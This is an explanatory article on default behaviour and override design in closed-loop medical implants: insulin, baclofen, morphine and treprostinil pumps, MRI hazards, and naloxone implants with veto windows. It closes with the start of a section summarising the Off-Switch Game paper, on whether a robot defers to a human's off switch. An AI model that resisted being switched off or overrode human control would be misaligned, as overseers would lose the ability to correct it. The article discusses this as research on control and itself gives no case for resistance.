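Alarms do work in some failures. They alerted all three patients whose Medtronic pumps had jammed on particles left over from manufacturing, MedTech Dive reported. The fault led to a recall of about 11,000 pumps, according to the Star Tribune. A pump with a known defect can remain in the body for years. In another Prometra recall, Flowonix decided in 2023 not to update the firmware in affected pumps implanted before January 2020, according to the FDA. Clinicians were to contact the company if they suspected that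 treatment had stopped.

Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness within an hour or two. In type 1 diabetes, stopping insulin completely lets glucose rise and makes the body burn fat for fuel, which turns the blood acidic (ketoacidosis). This can develop within several hours because pumps deliver only short-acting insulin, leaving no long-acting reserve. A short suspension is therefore a good response to falling glucose, but an indefinite one is a poor default.

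Treprostinil widens the blood vessels of people with pulmonary arterial hypertension, high pressure in the arteries between the heart and the lungs. The FDA's *Implantable System for Remodulin* says the agency approved a Medtronic implant for the drug in December 2017. 1stOncology's *Termination of a Material Definitive Agreement* (2021) reports that Medtronic and the drug's maker, United Therapeutics, later gave up on bringing the system to market. Doctors in Europe have used other implanted pumps.

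United Therapeutics' *Highlights of Prescribing Information* advises against stopping treprostinil abruptly because the patient's disease may worsen. The drug's half-life is about four hours, so roughly a quarter remains eight hours after delivery stops. A patient can restart at the same rate after an interruption of a few hours, but after a longer one a doctor may have to build up the dose again.

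The evidence for a dangerous rebound is weaker than it is for baclofen. Marcan Pharmaceuticals' *Product Monograph* (2025) reports that only three of 55 patients whose treatment was suddenly disrupted had worse symptoms, and that none had unstable circulation. Two of 11 patients who abruptly and permanently stopped the drug died within 24 hours, but both were already deteriorating, and the investigators did not attribute either death directly to the interruption. These numbers are too small to rule out a serious risk, and the caution on the labels is reasonable given how ill these patients are.

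Moderate overdoses of treprostinil also seem tolerable. Among 14 trial patients who received too much, United Therapeutics counted two with a worrying effect on circulation. A very large dose can be dangerous. *Venoarterial extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for vasoplegic shock after treprostinil refill* describes a 57-year-old man who accidentally received a month's supply while a nurse was refilling his implant. He went into shock and needed a machine to take over for his heart and lungs.

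| Drug | Harm from too much | Harm from stopping | Time until serious harm | Most defensible default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baclofen (spinal) | Slow breathing, seizures, coma | Fever, rigidity, organ failure, sometimes death | Excess: minutes to hours. Stopping: hours to a few days | Continue at a preset, capped rate and sound an alarm |
| Morphine (spinal) | Breathing slows or stops | Pain and withdrawal, rarely fatal | Excess: minutes to about a day. Stopping: distress within hours or days | Stop if an overdose is possible; otherwise continue at the preset rate |
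| Insulin | Unconsciousness, sometimes death | Ketoacidosis in type 1 diabetes | Excess: often one to three hours. Stopping: several hours | Pause for a limited time if glucose is low or may fall, then return to the basal rate |
| Treprostinil | Low blood pressure, shock after a very large dose | The lung disease may worsen | Excess: minutes after a large bolus. Stopping: uncertain, possibly within a day | Continue at the established rate, with a physical barrier to large doses |

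These defaults are judgements based on drug labels, case reports and a few trials. Closed-loop implants for the three drugs other than insulin are not yet in clinical use, so no trial has compared their fallback modes.

### Limits, basal rates and commands that expire

A closed-loop controller can do most harm when it works as designed on bad information. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* (Sriram, Abar and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a PID controller that gave blood-pressure drugs to anaesthetised pigs from a bedside pump. The controller's integral term helps when a patient responds weakly to a drug. But if a sensor sticks at a false reading, that term keeps growing and the controller requests more and more of the drug, so a safeguard outside the calculation has to block the excess.

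A dose limit can still work when the dosing algorithm fails if the pump enforces the limit separately. The algorithm calculates a rate and sends it to the pump, which delivers the drug at that rate only if it is within a set maximum. The pump stores this maximum in its own memory, so a bug in the algorithm cannot raise it.

OpenAPS, a volunteer project that publishes free software for automating worn insulin pumps, uses this arrangement and adds tighter limits in the algorithm. The highest temporary rate the software may request is the smallest of three numbers:

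maximum rate = min(pump's own maximum, 3 × highest scheduled basal rate, 4 × current scheduled basal rate)

Suppose the pump's maximum is 4 units an hour, the highest basal rate in the day's schedule is 1.2 and the current one is 0.8. The software may request up to 3.2 units an hour, the lowest of 4, 3.6 (three times the highest scheduled rate) and 3.2 (four times the current rate). If a bug disabled the software's limits, the pump would still ignore any request above 4.

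A cap on each dose is not enough if a device can repeat the dose. OpenAPS warns that insulin pumps limit the size of a bolus but generally not how often they deliver one, so a program that mistakenly repeated a permitted bolus could give a lethal amount. Its original algorithm, oref0, avoided boluses altogether for this reason, but some later programs give them. AndroidAPS's *Key AAPS features* describes a limit of half the insulin the user currently needs and a ceiling on the total active in the body. Those checks are useful, but they run in the same software that decides on the dose, so an implant should also have a limit in the pump itself on the total delivered over several hours.

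OpenAPS chose its original limits so that a user could always counteract the worst malfunction by eating fast-acting carbohydrate. This is a sensible standard for a user who is awake, but someone who sleeps through the alarm cannot eat. For a spinal pump that delivers baclofen, the equivalent of the carbohydrate would be an antidote, and baclofen has none.

Returning to a preset basal rate protects the patient when information is missing, but not when too much drug is requested. A clinician first stores a basal schedule in the pump, and the algorithm adjusts this schedule but never erases it. If readings stop or conflict, the device cancels the adjustment and returns to the stored schedule. The patient is then on ordinary open-loop treatment, which has long been used in people.

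The schedule may be out of date, however. If an algorithm has doubled someone's insulin every night for six months, the stored basal rate is now too low, but the nightly increases have kept this from showing. Unless clinicians regularly compare the stored rate with what the algorithm delivers, the fallback will dose the patient for the needs they had when they left the clinic. A basal rate also does not account for the drug already in the body.

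Giving each command a time limit keeps a pump from following an old command indefinitely if its controller stops working. In one open-source system, the algorithm tells the pump to run at a temporary rate for a fixed time, after which the pump automatically resumes its schedule. According to *Automated Adjustments*, from Loop, another free insulin program, each command lasts 30 minutes, and the software may replace it every five. While the system is working, new commands arrive before old ones expire, so the time limit has no effect. If the phone's battery dies, the last command expires and the pump returns to its schedule, even if nobody detects the failure.

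This puts a number on the worst case. With a limit of 3.2 units an hour and a basal rate of 0.8, the most extra insulin that a lost connection can leave running is

(3.2 − 0.8) × 0.5 hours = 1.2 units

Repeating a command by mistake does little harm, because the pump restarts the command's 30-minute period without adding a second dose. Commands to stop insulin also expire. When glucose is low, OpenAPS sets the rate to zero for 30 minutes at a time, so if the sensor or phone then fails, insulin resumes within half an hour. This prevents a forgotten suspension from causing ketoacidosis, but it may also restart insulin in someone whose glucose is still low.

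Letting commands expire suits any drug whose absence is dangerous, provided that the pump then returns to a working rate. A closed-loop baclofen pump could treat each adjustment as temporary and return to the clinician's programme if no new adjustment arrived. If the pump instead stopped delivery when a command expired, every lost signal would put the patient into withdrawal. The supporting experience is with worn insulin pumps, mostly among the projects' own users, so the right expiry time for another drug is unknown.

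### When a glucose sensor fails at night

These protections can conflict, as in this invented but realistic example. A person with type 1 diabetes has a basal rate of 1 unit of insulin an hour, and each unit lowers their glucose by 2 mmol/L. After a late dinner, the algorithm runs the pump at 3 units an hour for two hours. The pump is then due to deliver nothing for an hour to compensate. At 2 a.m. the sensor reads 10 mmol/L and fails before the algorithm has sent the command to pause. About 3 units beyond the normal basal supply are still active.

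OpenAPS publishes a simple formula for where glucose will end up:

eventual glucose = current glucose − (fall per unit × extra insulin on board)

If the pump returns to its basal rate, glucose falls to 10 − (2 × 3) = 4 mmol/L, which is borderline hypoglycaemia. Every hour at the old rate of 3 units adds 2 units to the extra insulin, and every hour with the pump stopped subtracts 1. The table also covers the case where the sensor was already failing and true glucose was only 7 mmol/L.

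| What the pump does until 7 a.m. | Eventual glucose if the last reading was right | Eventual glucose if the true value was 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the last rate | Impossibly low (severe hypoglycaemia) | Impossibly low (severe hypoglycaemia) |
| Returns to the basal rate | 4 mmol/L | 1 mmol/L |
| Stops | 14 mmol/L | 11 mmol/L |
| Stops for 1 hour, then returns to the basal rate | 6 mmol/L | 3 mmol/L |
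| Stops for 2.5 hours, then returns to the basal rate | 9 mmol/L | 6 mmol/L |

Holding the last rate is clearly the worst choice, because it prolongs a correction that was meant to be brief. Even half an hour at that rate would bring the eventual glucose value down to 2 mmol/L if the last reading was right. Stopping until morning avoids hypoglycaemia, but by 7 a.m. the person has had no new insulin for five hours and may be close to ketoacidosis, a risk that the glucose figures do not show. Returning immediately to the basal rate cancels the pause that was supposed to balance the earlier dose, although it sounds like the most cautious option.

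The pause of two and a half hours gives a tolerable result whether or not the last reading was right. To choose it, the device must keep a record of what it has delivered and allow for an error in the reading that justified the dose. The arithmetic is crude because it leaves out any dinner still being digested and the glucose that the liver releases in an emergency. The device should also wake the person, who could find the true value with a finger-prick and then eat some sugar or restart the basal rate early.

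A later OpenAPS algorithm, oref1, prepares for this kind of failure. Before it gives a small automatic bolus, it sets the basal rate to zero for long enough to bring glucose back into range even if the user absorbs no more food. It delivers the bolus, which is at most a third of the insulin it calculates is needed, only after checking that the pump has accepted the pause. The pause is therefore already set if the sensor fails a minute later. An implant that releases insulin into the abdomen would need different timings, because both the excess insulin and the protection from the last dose would probably wear off sooner.

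### What happens in an MRI scanner

An MRI scanner's magnet can disable a pump's controls, so protection during a scan has to be mechanical. The Prometra pump stores its drug under pressure behind an inlet valve and an outlet valve. Flowonix's *Dringend veiligheidsbericht voor klanten* (2019), a safety notice to Dutch doctors, explains that a strong magnetic field can open both valves at once. The pump can then empty its reservoir into the patient. A full 20 mL reservoir of morphine at 25 mg/mL contains 500 mg.

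Doctors originally had to prevent this by removing all the drug before a scan. Some failed to follow the instructions, and patients were injured. Flowonix responded by relabelling the first Prometra model as unsafe in any MRI scanner. It no longer sold that model to new patients in Europe, but some people there still had one.

In the Prometra II, the surge of escaping drug shuts the flow-activated safety valve without a sensor reading or a command. Flowonix says no more than 10 microlitres escapes, which is 0.25 mg of morphine at a concentration of 25 mg/mL. The valve would therefore hold back all but one part in 2,000 of a full reservoir.

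Flowonix's US manual, *Prometra II Programmable Pump*, warns that the pump's valve may not close when less than 1 mL remains in the reservoir, and the patient could then receive all of it at once. At 25 mg/mL, that is up to 25 mg of morphine, a hundred times the amount that normally escapes. The manual strongly recommends removing the drug before a scan and reserves scans with a filled pump for emergencies, although a company announcement in Asian Hospital & Healthcare Management (2015), when the pump won US approval, said patients could have a scan without having the drug removed.

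The valve also stays shut after the scan. To reset it, staff have to empty the reservoir with a needle and then, as Flowonix instructs, program a two-minute bolus that runs while the pump is dry. Until they do, the patient gets no drug. The valve is a good fail-safe for morphine. It also protects baclofen patients from an overdose, but a baclofen patient who goes home with it closed risks withdrawal.

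Medtronic's SynchroMed pumps behave differently because a motor drives the drug out. The scanner's magnet stops the rotor and pauses delivery, and the motor should start again once the patient leaves the scanner. Even for baclofen, a pause the length of a scan is short compared with the hours that withdrawal usually takes to develop. The danger is that the pump may not restart. Medtronic says the pump typically detects within 20 minutes that the motor has recovered, but warns that delivery may take up to 24 hours to resume. If the pump lies at right angles to the scanner's long axis, the motor may stall permanently.

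Medtronic advises clinicians not to stop the pump before an MRI scan, because "stopped pump" mode can delay detection of a stalled motor. Stopping the pump would also achieve nothing useful, since the scanner's magnet stops the rotor anyway.

Sometimes a person has to restart the pump. Interference can put a SynchroMed II into telemetry mode, in which it is ready to communicate with a programmer. If this happens while an alarm is sounding, the pump will not resume delivery until someone checks it with a clinician's programmer or the patient's own handset, according to Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA. Medtronic (2023) had received complaints of withdrawal or returning symptoms after nobody made that check. None was serious, and treatment resumed once someone checked the pump. Giving patients a handset that can restart delivery is an inexpensive way to protect them if they know they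 have to use it.

### Emptying the reservoir

If the software has failed or staff don't have the programming device, they can still stop most implanted pumps by removing the drug. Medtronic's procedure for its spinal pumps requires syringes, a clamp or stopcock, antiseptic, and a 22-gauge non-coring needle, which pierces the pump's rubber seal without cutting a piece out of it.

To empty the pump, a clinician finds it by touch and pushes a needle through the skin and the seal at the pump's centre until the needle touches the metal floor of the port. They then open the clamp and draw the fluid out slowly until bubbles stop forming and the syringe pulls against a vacuum. Emptying a 40 mL pump takes at least two fills of a 20 mL syringe, with the clamp closed in between.

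It is hard to tell where the needle is because the top of the pump is also metal and can feel like the floor of the port, and scar tissue can feel like the seal. Medtronic suggests asking a colleague for help or using X-rays if the pump is hard to locate, and warns against forcing the needle. The catheter access port is a separate opening that takes a thinner needle and leads to the spinal fluid instead of the reservoir. Only healthcare professionals should attempt any of this, so a relative at home has no equivalent way to intervene.

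Emptying the reservoir may leave some drug in the catheter, and the team must then refill the pump or find another way to give the drug. For baclofen, the team needs a supply of the drug and a specialist available within hours.

The amount of drug staff withdraw from the pump is also useful evidence, which is one reason Medtronic asks them to record it. If a pump should contain 12 mL and staff withdraw 7 mL, it has delivered too much or leaked. *Unexpected Acceleration in Treprostinil Delivery Administered by a Lenus Pro® Implantable Pump* describes a woman whose implant lost 40% of its flow because of a clot in the catheter. The electronic flow sensor should have raised an alarm but did not, and her doctors discovered the problem only from the extra drug left in the reservoir. Over the next few years, they found less and less drug at each refill because the pump was running too fast.

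## Naloxone implants that act unless the patient objects

Naloxone pushes opioids off their receptors in the brain and can restore normal breathing within minutes. In a suspected overdose, the safe default for a naloxone implant is to release the drug without waiting for approval.

An opioid overdose can cause permanent brain damage within three minutes and death within four to six, according to Cell Press' *Implantable device detects opioid overdose and automatically administers naloxone in animal trials*. Imtiaz, Bandoian and Santoro (2021) write in *Hypoxia driven opioid targeted automated device for overdose rescue* that confusion can set in quickly enough to stop people from giving themselves the antidote. A confused patient can't be relied on to approve a dose.

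Often nobody else is there to help when someone overdoses. *Acceptability and usability of a respiratory biosensor for drug overdose detection* (Hnízdilová, Radley and colleagues, 2026) reports that 68% of drug deaths in 2020 in Tayside, the Scottish health region that includes Dundee, occurred when people were using alone. *Willingness to use a wearable device capable of detecting and reversing overdose* (Kanter, Gallagher and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which 52% of fatal overdoses had no witness and another 27% had a bystander who did not recognise the symptoms.

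In 2024, two research teams described implants, the Naloximeter and iSOS, that monitor the body for signs of an overdose, warn the user, and release naloxone unless the user cancels within seconds. A defibrillator vest already applies the same rule in people. *Sudden cardiac death while waiting* describes the vest, which has been available since 2001 and sounds an alarm when it detects a dangerous heart rhythm. A conscious wearer can press a button to delay the shock, and a wearer who does not respond receives it.

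### The Naloximeter

*An autonomous implantable device for the prevention of death from opioid overdose* (Ciatti, Vázquez-Guardado and colleagues, 2024) describes a device about three-quarters the size of a pacemaker that sits under the skin. The device shines red and near-infrared light into the surrounding tissue. Blood that has lost its oxygen absorbs more red light and less near-infrared, so the device can estimate tissue oxygen from the light that returns. It sends its readings by Bluetooth to an app on the user's phone.

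Every ten seconds, an algorithm checks four things: whether the tissue is absorbing more red light, how fast its oxygen is falling, how low the oxygen is, and how much the person is moving. It checks movement because movement disturbs the optical signal and because someone in an overdose tends to be still. The algorithm records an "event" only if all four measures cross their thresholds, so the device won't start a rescue if any one sign is missing.

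The phone warns the user after an unbroken 30-second run of events. If the previous ten minutes of movement suggest that the user is asleep, the run must last 60 seconds, because obstructive sleep apnoea, in which the airway repeatedly closes during sleep, also lowers oxygen. If the user doesn't acknowledge the warning within ten seconds, the implant releases naloxone and the phone sends an emergency alert. According to Northwestern University's licensing notice, *Closed-Loop Implantable System for Automated Opioid Overdose Detection and Reversal*, the alert goes to 911 with the person's location. WashU's *Implantable device may prevent death from opioid overdose*, a press release from the other university involved, gives the time to respond as 30 seconds, but the timings in the animal experiments fit ten.

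The team built two versions with human use in mind. One pumps 3 mL of naloxone solution into a vein through a catheter and takes up to six minutes to empty. The other pushes a needle into the tissue beside the implant and delivers 1.5 mL within 25 seconds, either as one dose or as two halves. A user who noticed a false alarm late could in principle stop part of the six-minute infusion, but would have almost no chance of interrupting the injection.

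To test the detection rule, the researchers gave a freely moving pig 30 micrograms of fentanyl per kilogram of body weight, roughly the dose that US authorities estimate would kill a person. The algorithm recorded its first event after 37 seconds, issued a warning at 67 and started the rescue at 77. In a second experiment with an awake pig, the algorithm detected the overdose at 55 seconds and started the rescue at 65. A tracer mixed with the naloxone reached the blood within a minute of the pump starting, and the pig's oxygen level returned to baseline within ten minutes of the overdose. In a comparison run without the rescue, the researchers had to step in to keep the animal alive.

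They also tested the implant in pigs under anaesthetic, which let them monitor breathing and blood gases closely. One pig received a smaller dose, 2.5 micrograms per kilogram, two weeks after surgery. The implant started the rescue after 100 seconds, and the pig's breathing rate returned to normal within the next five minutes. When the pig received the same dose without a rescue, it stopped breathing at two minutes. The team reports four rescues of this kind.

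In three rats implanted with a miniature version, blood oxygen recovered to 90% in an average of 4.5 minutes. Recovery took 3.7 minutes in four rats that a researcher injected with naloxone by hand after 60 seconds, and 23 minutes in four that got no naloxone. Because the untreated rats also recovered, the experiment is evidence that the implant speeds recovery, but not that it saves lives.

In another pig, the implant detected the overdose but failed to reverse it. The researchers had left off the catheter, so the pump released the naloxone under the skin. The implant responded one minute after the fentanyl dose, but very little naloxone had reached the blood even after five minutes, and the pig needed a manual rescue. Ciatti and colleagues suspect that scar tissue around the implant held the drug back. The needle version is meant to pierce such tissue, but the team has not yet compared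 it in detail with the catheter version.

The evidence on false alarms comes from three 24-hour recordings in freely moving pigs. In the example Ciatti and colleagues describe, estimated oxygen approached dangerous levels several times and the algorithm recorded scattered events, but none lasted long enough to trigger a warning. That result is encouraging, but it can't rule out frequent false alarms. If they occur at random at a rate of r per day, the chance of seeing none in three days is e^(−3r), which is still 5% when r is 1, so the recordings are barely compatible with one false alarm a day. The pigs were also healthy and had taken no opioids, whereas an opioid user's oxygen may dip after an ordinary dose.

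A more basic weakness is that the Naloximeter depends on a phone. The team says that a version for patients would have to analyse the data on the implant itself in case the Bluetooth link failed. Until then, a patient whose connection drops gets neither the warning nor the naloxone. The implant's battery also needs recharging about once a week.

### iSOS

Hen-Wei Huang, Peter Chai and colleagues presented iSOS, the "implantable system for opioid safety", in the journal *Device* in August 2024. The prototype measures 8 by 12 by 78 mm. A doctor could insert it under local anaesthetic, according to Harvard Gazette's *Implantable device responds to opioid overdose*. It monitors heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and blood oxygen. According to MIT's *An implantable sensor could reverse opioid overdoses*, the team found in animals that fentanyl first lowers the heart rate and then quickly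 slows breathing. The device's algorithm uses this sequence to distinguish an overdose from conditions such as sleep apnoea.

iSOS makes its decision on a processor inside the implant, so it can detect an overdose without a phone. When it does, the implant buzzes and the phone shows an alert. In Popular Science's *First-of-its-kind implant detects and treats opioid overdoses*, senior author Giovanni Traverso says that the user can cancel in the app within 10 to 30 seconds, depending on whether the overdose appears to be rapid or slow. If the user doesn't cancel, a pump pushes 10 mg of naloxone into the tissue in about ten seconds.

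Naloxone nasal sprays commonly contain 4 mg. The team chose the larger dose because fentanyl overdoses often need more than one spray, but it also raises the risk of precipitated withdrawal, the sudden and severe withdrawal that naloxone can cause in someone dependent on opioids. Traverso responds that withdrawal is preferable to death, which is right in a real overdose. But a false alarm would risk causing withdrawal in someone who isn't overdosing, so the larger dose makes an accurate detector and a working veto more important.

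The implant revived 24 of 25 overdosed pigs within 3.2 minutes. With so few animals, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%. The revival rate also does not measure how often iSOS would release naloxone without an overdose, and Traverso accepts that sleep apnoea and benzodiazepine intoxication can produce signals similar to those of an overdose.

Unlike the Naloximeter, the iSOS prototype doesn't call emergency services, which survivors may need if the naloxone wears off too soon. Naloxone also doesn't reverse some drugs that dealers now mix with fentanyl. In *Use of a Shoulder-Mounted Wearable Sensor Prototype Designed to Detect Opioid-Related Overdose*, Roth, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) give the veterinary sedatives xylazine and medetomidine as examples. Someone who has taken these may need help with breathing rather than a second dose of naloxone.

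### Human trials and successors

Neither implant appears to have entered human trials by December 2026. In 2024, the iSOS team hoped to start them within three to five years. Sukel reported in *A device to reverse opioid overdose* (2025) that the device was not ready and that the researchers wanted to record signals from patients who receive opioids during surgery. Those recordings could show whether the pattern found in animals also occurs in people, although an operating theatre is a much more controlled setting than a real overdose.

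Drugs that block opioids continuously are further along in development. In January, ReacX Pharmaceuticals (2026) announced a first trial, in about 24 healthy volunteers, of an implant designed to release the opioid blocker nalmefene for six months. *A drug that could prevent opioid overdose and discourage relapse* (Petrie, 2026) reports that researchers in San Antonio are launching the first human trial of MCAM, which blocked the effects of opioids for weeks after a single dose in animals. These products need no detector or veto window, but they also give the user no dose to cancel and would put anyone still dependent on opioids into withdrawal. ReacX intends its implant for people who have already been through detoxification.

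A newer automatic design has no veto. *A Fentanyl‐Responsive Microneedle Patch for Harm Reduction* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a worn patch whose tiny needles contain porous particles filled with naloxone. DNA strands cap the pores and open when they bind fentanyl, releasing more naloxone at higher fentanyl concentrations. The patch reversed the effects of fentanyl in mice. It needs no battery or phone, but it also sends no warning, so the wearer can override it only by peeling it off.

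The patch responds to fentanyl, whereas the two implants respond to the body's reaction. Tolerance makes this difference important, because an amount that would kill a new user may barely affect someone who has taken opioids for years. The patch could give that person naloxone after every dose of fentanyl, even those that pose no immediate danger. Zhao and colleagues ran their laboratory release tests at concentrations well above those in the body, so how much naloxone a person would get is still uncertain.

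### How long to wait

A longer veto window gives an awake user more time to cancel a false alarm, but it prolongs the loss of oxygen in a real overdose. Ciatti and colleagues measured the second effect in pigs. At fentanyl doses above 10 micrograms per kilogram, tissue oxygen fell by about 10.4 percentage points a minute, so

oxygen lost = 10.4 × (window in seconds ÷ 60)

Oxygen would fall by about 1.7 points during a ten-second window for the patient to object, and by about 10 points during a 60-second window. Oxygen in blood samples fell faster, by 13.9 points a minute, or 2.3 points in ten seconds. The rate varied considerably between pigs and even between tests on the same pig.

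Nobody has measured how quickly users of these implants would respond to a warning, so any estimate of the benefit depends on an assumption. One simple assumption is that awake users respond at random moments, with an average delay of τ seconds. The share who cancel a false alarm within w seconds is then 1 − e^(−w/τ).

| Veto window | Tissue oxygen lost in a real overdose | Awake users who cancel in time if τ is 10 seconds | Awake users who cancel in time if τ is 30 seconds |
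|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | 0% | 0% |
| 10 seconds | 1.7 points | 63% | 28% |
| 30 seconds | 5.2 points | 95% | 63% |
| 60 seconds | 10.4 points | Almost all | 86% |

Choosing a window means weighing withdrawal in one person against oxygen loss in another. Let R be the number of false alarms in awake users for every real overdose. Let K be the extra delay, in seconds, that the designer would accept in one real overdose to spare one person an unnecessary dose. Each added second delays one rescue by a second, but lets some more users cancel false alarms. The two effects balance at

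best window = τ × ln(R × K ÷ τ)

If R × K is no greater than τ, it is best to have no window. When τ and K are both ten seconds, the formula gives a window of 10 × ln R seconds, where R is the number of false alarms per overdose. The best window is then zero for one false alarm per overdose, 11 seconds for three, and 30 seconds for twenty. On these assumptions, the Naloximeter's ten-second window suits a detector that produces about three false alarms per overdose.

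The model counts every second of delay as equally harmful, so it underestimates the harm of long veto windows. A person can probably tolerate a delay when oxygen first starts to fall, but not an equal delay once the brain is already short of it. An implant that is slow to detect an overdose should therefore allow less time for a veto.

The defibrillator vest gives some idea of what R might be in people. *High Incidence of Inappropriate Alarms in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillators* reports 10,653 alarms among 456 Swiss patients who wore the vest for an average of two months, or about 12 per patient per month. Of the 2,996 alarms that lasted at least 30 seconds, only 111 were for the dangerous rhythms the vest treats. That is 26 false alarms for each real one, which would justify a window of about 33 seconds with the same τ and K. Most of the false alarms came from electrical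 artefacts at electrodes on the skin, so a sensor under the skin may do better, but sleep apnoea and sedatives could also cause false alarms.

The vest also provides some evidence that people can use a veto. In *No beneficial use of the wearable cardioverter defibrillator*, five of 18 patients stopped shocks themselves, and nobody received an inappropriate one. However, these patients had a button on the device and had not just taken an opioid. Frequent alarms are a problem even when the veto works. *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators* lists disturbed sleep and anxiety among the reasons patients stop wearing the vest as directed.

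A designer could also give users more time to object without delaying the naloxone. The Naloximeter takes 30 seconds to confirm an overdose before it warns anyone, and oxygen falls about 5.2 points in that time, three times as much as during the veto window. If it buzzed at the first event, the user would have 40 seconds to respond. The drawback is that every isolated event, like those in the healthy pigs, would set off the buzzer. iSOS varies the window with the speed of the overdose, which makes sense because if oxygen is falling a third as fast, it drops no further in 30 seconds than it otherwise would in ten.

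### What silence means

Consent normally requires that a person understands what they are agreeing to and is able to refuse. An unconscious user can do neither during a ten-second warning, so any real consent came earlier, when they agreed to have an implant that releases naloxone unless they object. How far that agreement binds them, and whether they can later have the implant disabled, depends on who holds override authority.

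If the oxygen level of a user with sleep apnoea drops for more than a minute during the night, a notification appears on their phone. If they don't respond within ten seconds, the implant releases naloxone. Their silence is weak evidence of an overdose, because healthy sleepers don't answer notifications either, and it isn't consent. A user who takes methadone, an opioid that doctors prescribe for addiction, may wake in withdrawal.

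If the alarm is strong enough to wake a healthy sleeper, a patient's failure to respond is stronger evidence of an overdose. iSOS uses sound and vibration to wake the patient, although nobody knows how reliably this works. Waking normally ends an episode of apnoea, so the sensor should soon show oxygen rising. This rise is a better test of whether to cancel the dose than a puzzle on a screen, which a person who has just woken might fail. The device could let the patient cancel with a simple press, keep monitoring, and warn again if oxygen did not recover.

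The two implants fail in different ways when the phone is out of reach. If a Naloximeter user leaves the phone in the next room, still within Bluetooth range, nobody sees the warning and the implant releases its drug, so the user's silence can't count as consent. If the user walks out of range, the system stops detecting overdoses and can't respond to one. An iSOS user would feel the buzz and would still get the drug in an overdose, but the cancel control that Traverso describes is in the app. A user whose phone battery was flat would know that an unnecessary dose was coming and be unable to stop it.

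These failures would not be rare among the people at highest risk. More than half of Roth and colleagues' 23 participants were homeless, and the researchers list phone access among the obstacles homeless people face in taking part in studies. An alertness test would be useless if the user had no control within reach. A pattern of firm taps on the skin over the implant could serve as both the control and the test, if the implant could reliably distinguish the taps from the user rolling over in bed.

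A confused user may cancel a rescue that they need. *The opioid flexion phenotype* describes the "nodding" of people on fentanyl, who drift between drowsiness and brief unresponsiveness over several minutes. Touch or speech can partly rouse them, and they may then improve for a while or become less responsive. A buzzing implant could wake someone just enough to silence it. The Naloximeter's published rule requires only that the user acknowledge the warning, so one press would stop the rescue.

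Here the press is the misleading signal, and the case for requiring proof of alertness is strongest. The app could ask the user to copy three digits that change each time, and treat a wrong answer as no response. If this took ten seconds longer than a single tap, the user's oxygen level would fall another 1.7 points in a real overdose. Some people who were awake but had poor eyesight or were driving would also get naloxone they did not want. A correct answer shows only that the user is alert at that moment, and a nodding user might pass and lose consciousness a minute later.

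It would be safer if cancelling only postponed the dose, as the button on the defibrillator vest postpones the shock. The implant would keep measuring and, after perhaps 30 seconds, warn again if the signs persisted. Each mistaken press would then let the user's oxygen fall by about 5.2 points, whereas a permanent cancellation could kill the user. Postponements would need a limit while oxygen was still falling, because a confused person could press the button repeatedly.

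A test of alertness would not stop an alert user from cancelling a dose for fear of withdrawal. Most of the people Roth and colleagues interviewed had been through painful withdrawal after naloxone revived them. As a group, the participants preferred a device that called for help over one that injected the drug, and one man said he "wouldn't trust" an automatic injector. One woman disagreed, calling sickness her "last worry" because, unlike death, it is fixable. Some participants also feared that an emergency call would bring the police, and that fear would give a Naloximeter user a second reason to cancel a correct warning.

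This user's cancellation is a real refusal, but it may rest on a mistaken belief. People can feel well while their oxygen is falling, and the pigs that received the larger doses of fentanyl were severely short of oxygen within three minutes. If the device respects the refusal for 30 seconds and then measures again, the user can avoid an unnecessary dose without refusing treatment for the rest of the night. A user who is unconscious by the second warning cannot object, so their silence is not a choice to accept the dose, as it could have been at the first warning.

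Designers can also give people fewer reasons to cancel. The Naloximeter's needle version could give half its dose first and hold back the rest unless breathing stayed slow, although nobody has tested in people whether half is enough. The emergency alert could go to a friend if the user preferred. Roth and colleagues found strong support for choices of this kind, but their evidence comes from 16 interviews with people who had spent a week wearing a sensor that released no drug. In the larger survey by Kanter and colleagues, whose respondents had never used the devices in question, 67% said they would probably wear one that detected an overdose and gave naloxone, and 71% said the same of one that alerted medical responders.

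## When an override helps the patient and when it harms

An override lets a person correct a device's mistakes, but it also lets them spoil its good decisions. Let e be the chance that an automatic dose is wrong, d the chance that the person then corrects it, and f the chance that they wrongly change a dose that was right. Let H be the harm from leaving a wrong dose alone, and h the harm from changing a right one. On average, the override is then worth this much per dose:

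value = e·d·H − (1 − e)·f·h

Suppose that 1% of automatic doses are wrong, and that the person corrects half of those but also changes 2% of the right ones. If H is the harm from a wrong dose and h is the harm from a mistaken override, overrides prevent an average harm of 0.01 × 0.5 × H = 0.005H per dose and cause 0.99 × 0.02 × h = 0.0198h. If H and h are equal, overrides do about four times as much harm as good. If H is ten times h, the patient is better off with overrides, by 0.05h − 0.0198h = 0.0302h per dose. Overrides break even when H is about four times h.

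| Situation | e | d | f | The override helps if H/h is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1% | 50% | 2% | 4 |
| A device with a tenth of the errors | 0.1% | 50% | 2% | 40 |
| The same better device, with a user who has stopped paying attention | 0.1% | 10% | 2% | 200 |
| The original device, when a finger-prick test disagrees with the sensor | 30% | 50% | 2% | 0.1 |

As devices improve, right doses outnumber wrong ones by more, so the same rate of mistaken overrides does relatively more damage. A very reliable device may still need a stop control, because the errors that remain may be the worst ones, such as a stuck sensor that drives the dose up all night. H would then rise as e fell.

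Evidence of a fault changes the result more than anything else in the table. The 30% is an assumed figure, but any independent sign of a fault raises e for that dose, and overriding then makes sense even if the two harms are equal. A finger-prick test before a manual dose is therefore more useful than a general warning to be careful. The example applies only when a person is thinking of stepping in. It can't apply to every dose, because a pump that adjusts its rate every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and people don't wrongly change six of them.

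The harms also depend on the kind of override. If someone needlessly pauses an insulin pump for half an hour, glucose will usually rise a little before the algorithm corrects it. A needless extra bolus can cause severely low glucose, and no one can remove the insulin once the pump has delivered it. An insulin pump should therefore make pausing easy and require a check before extra doses. Spinal baclofen is different because a long pause is itself dangerous.

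### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper on controlling AI, gives a more general version of this calculation. It analyses a single decision by a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

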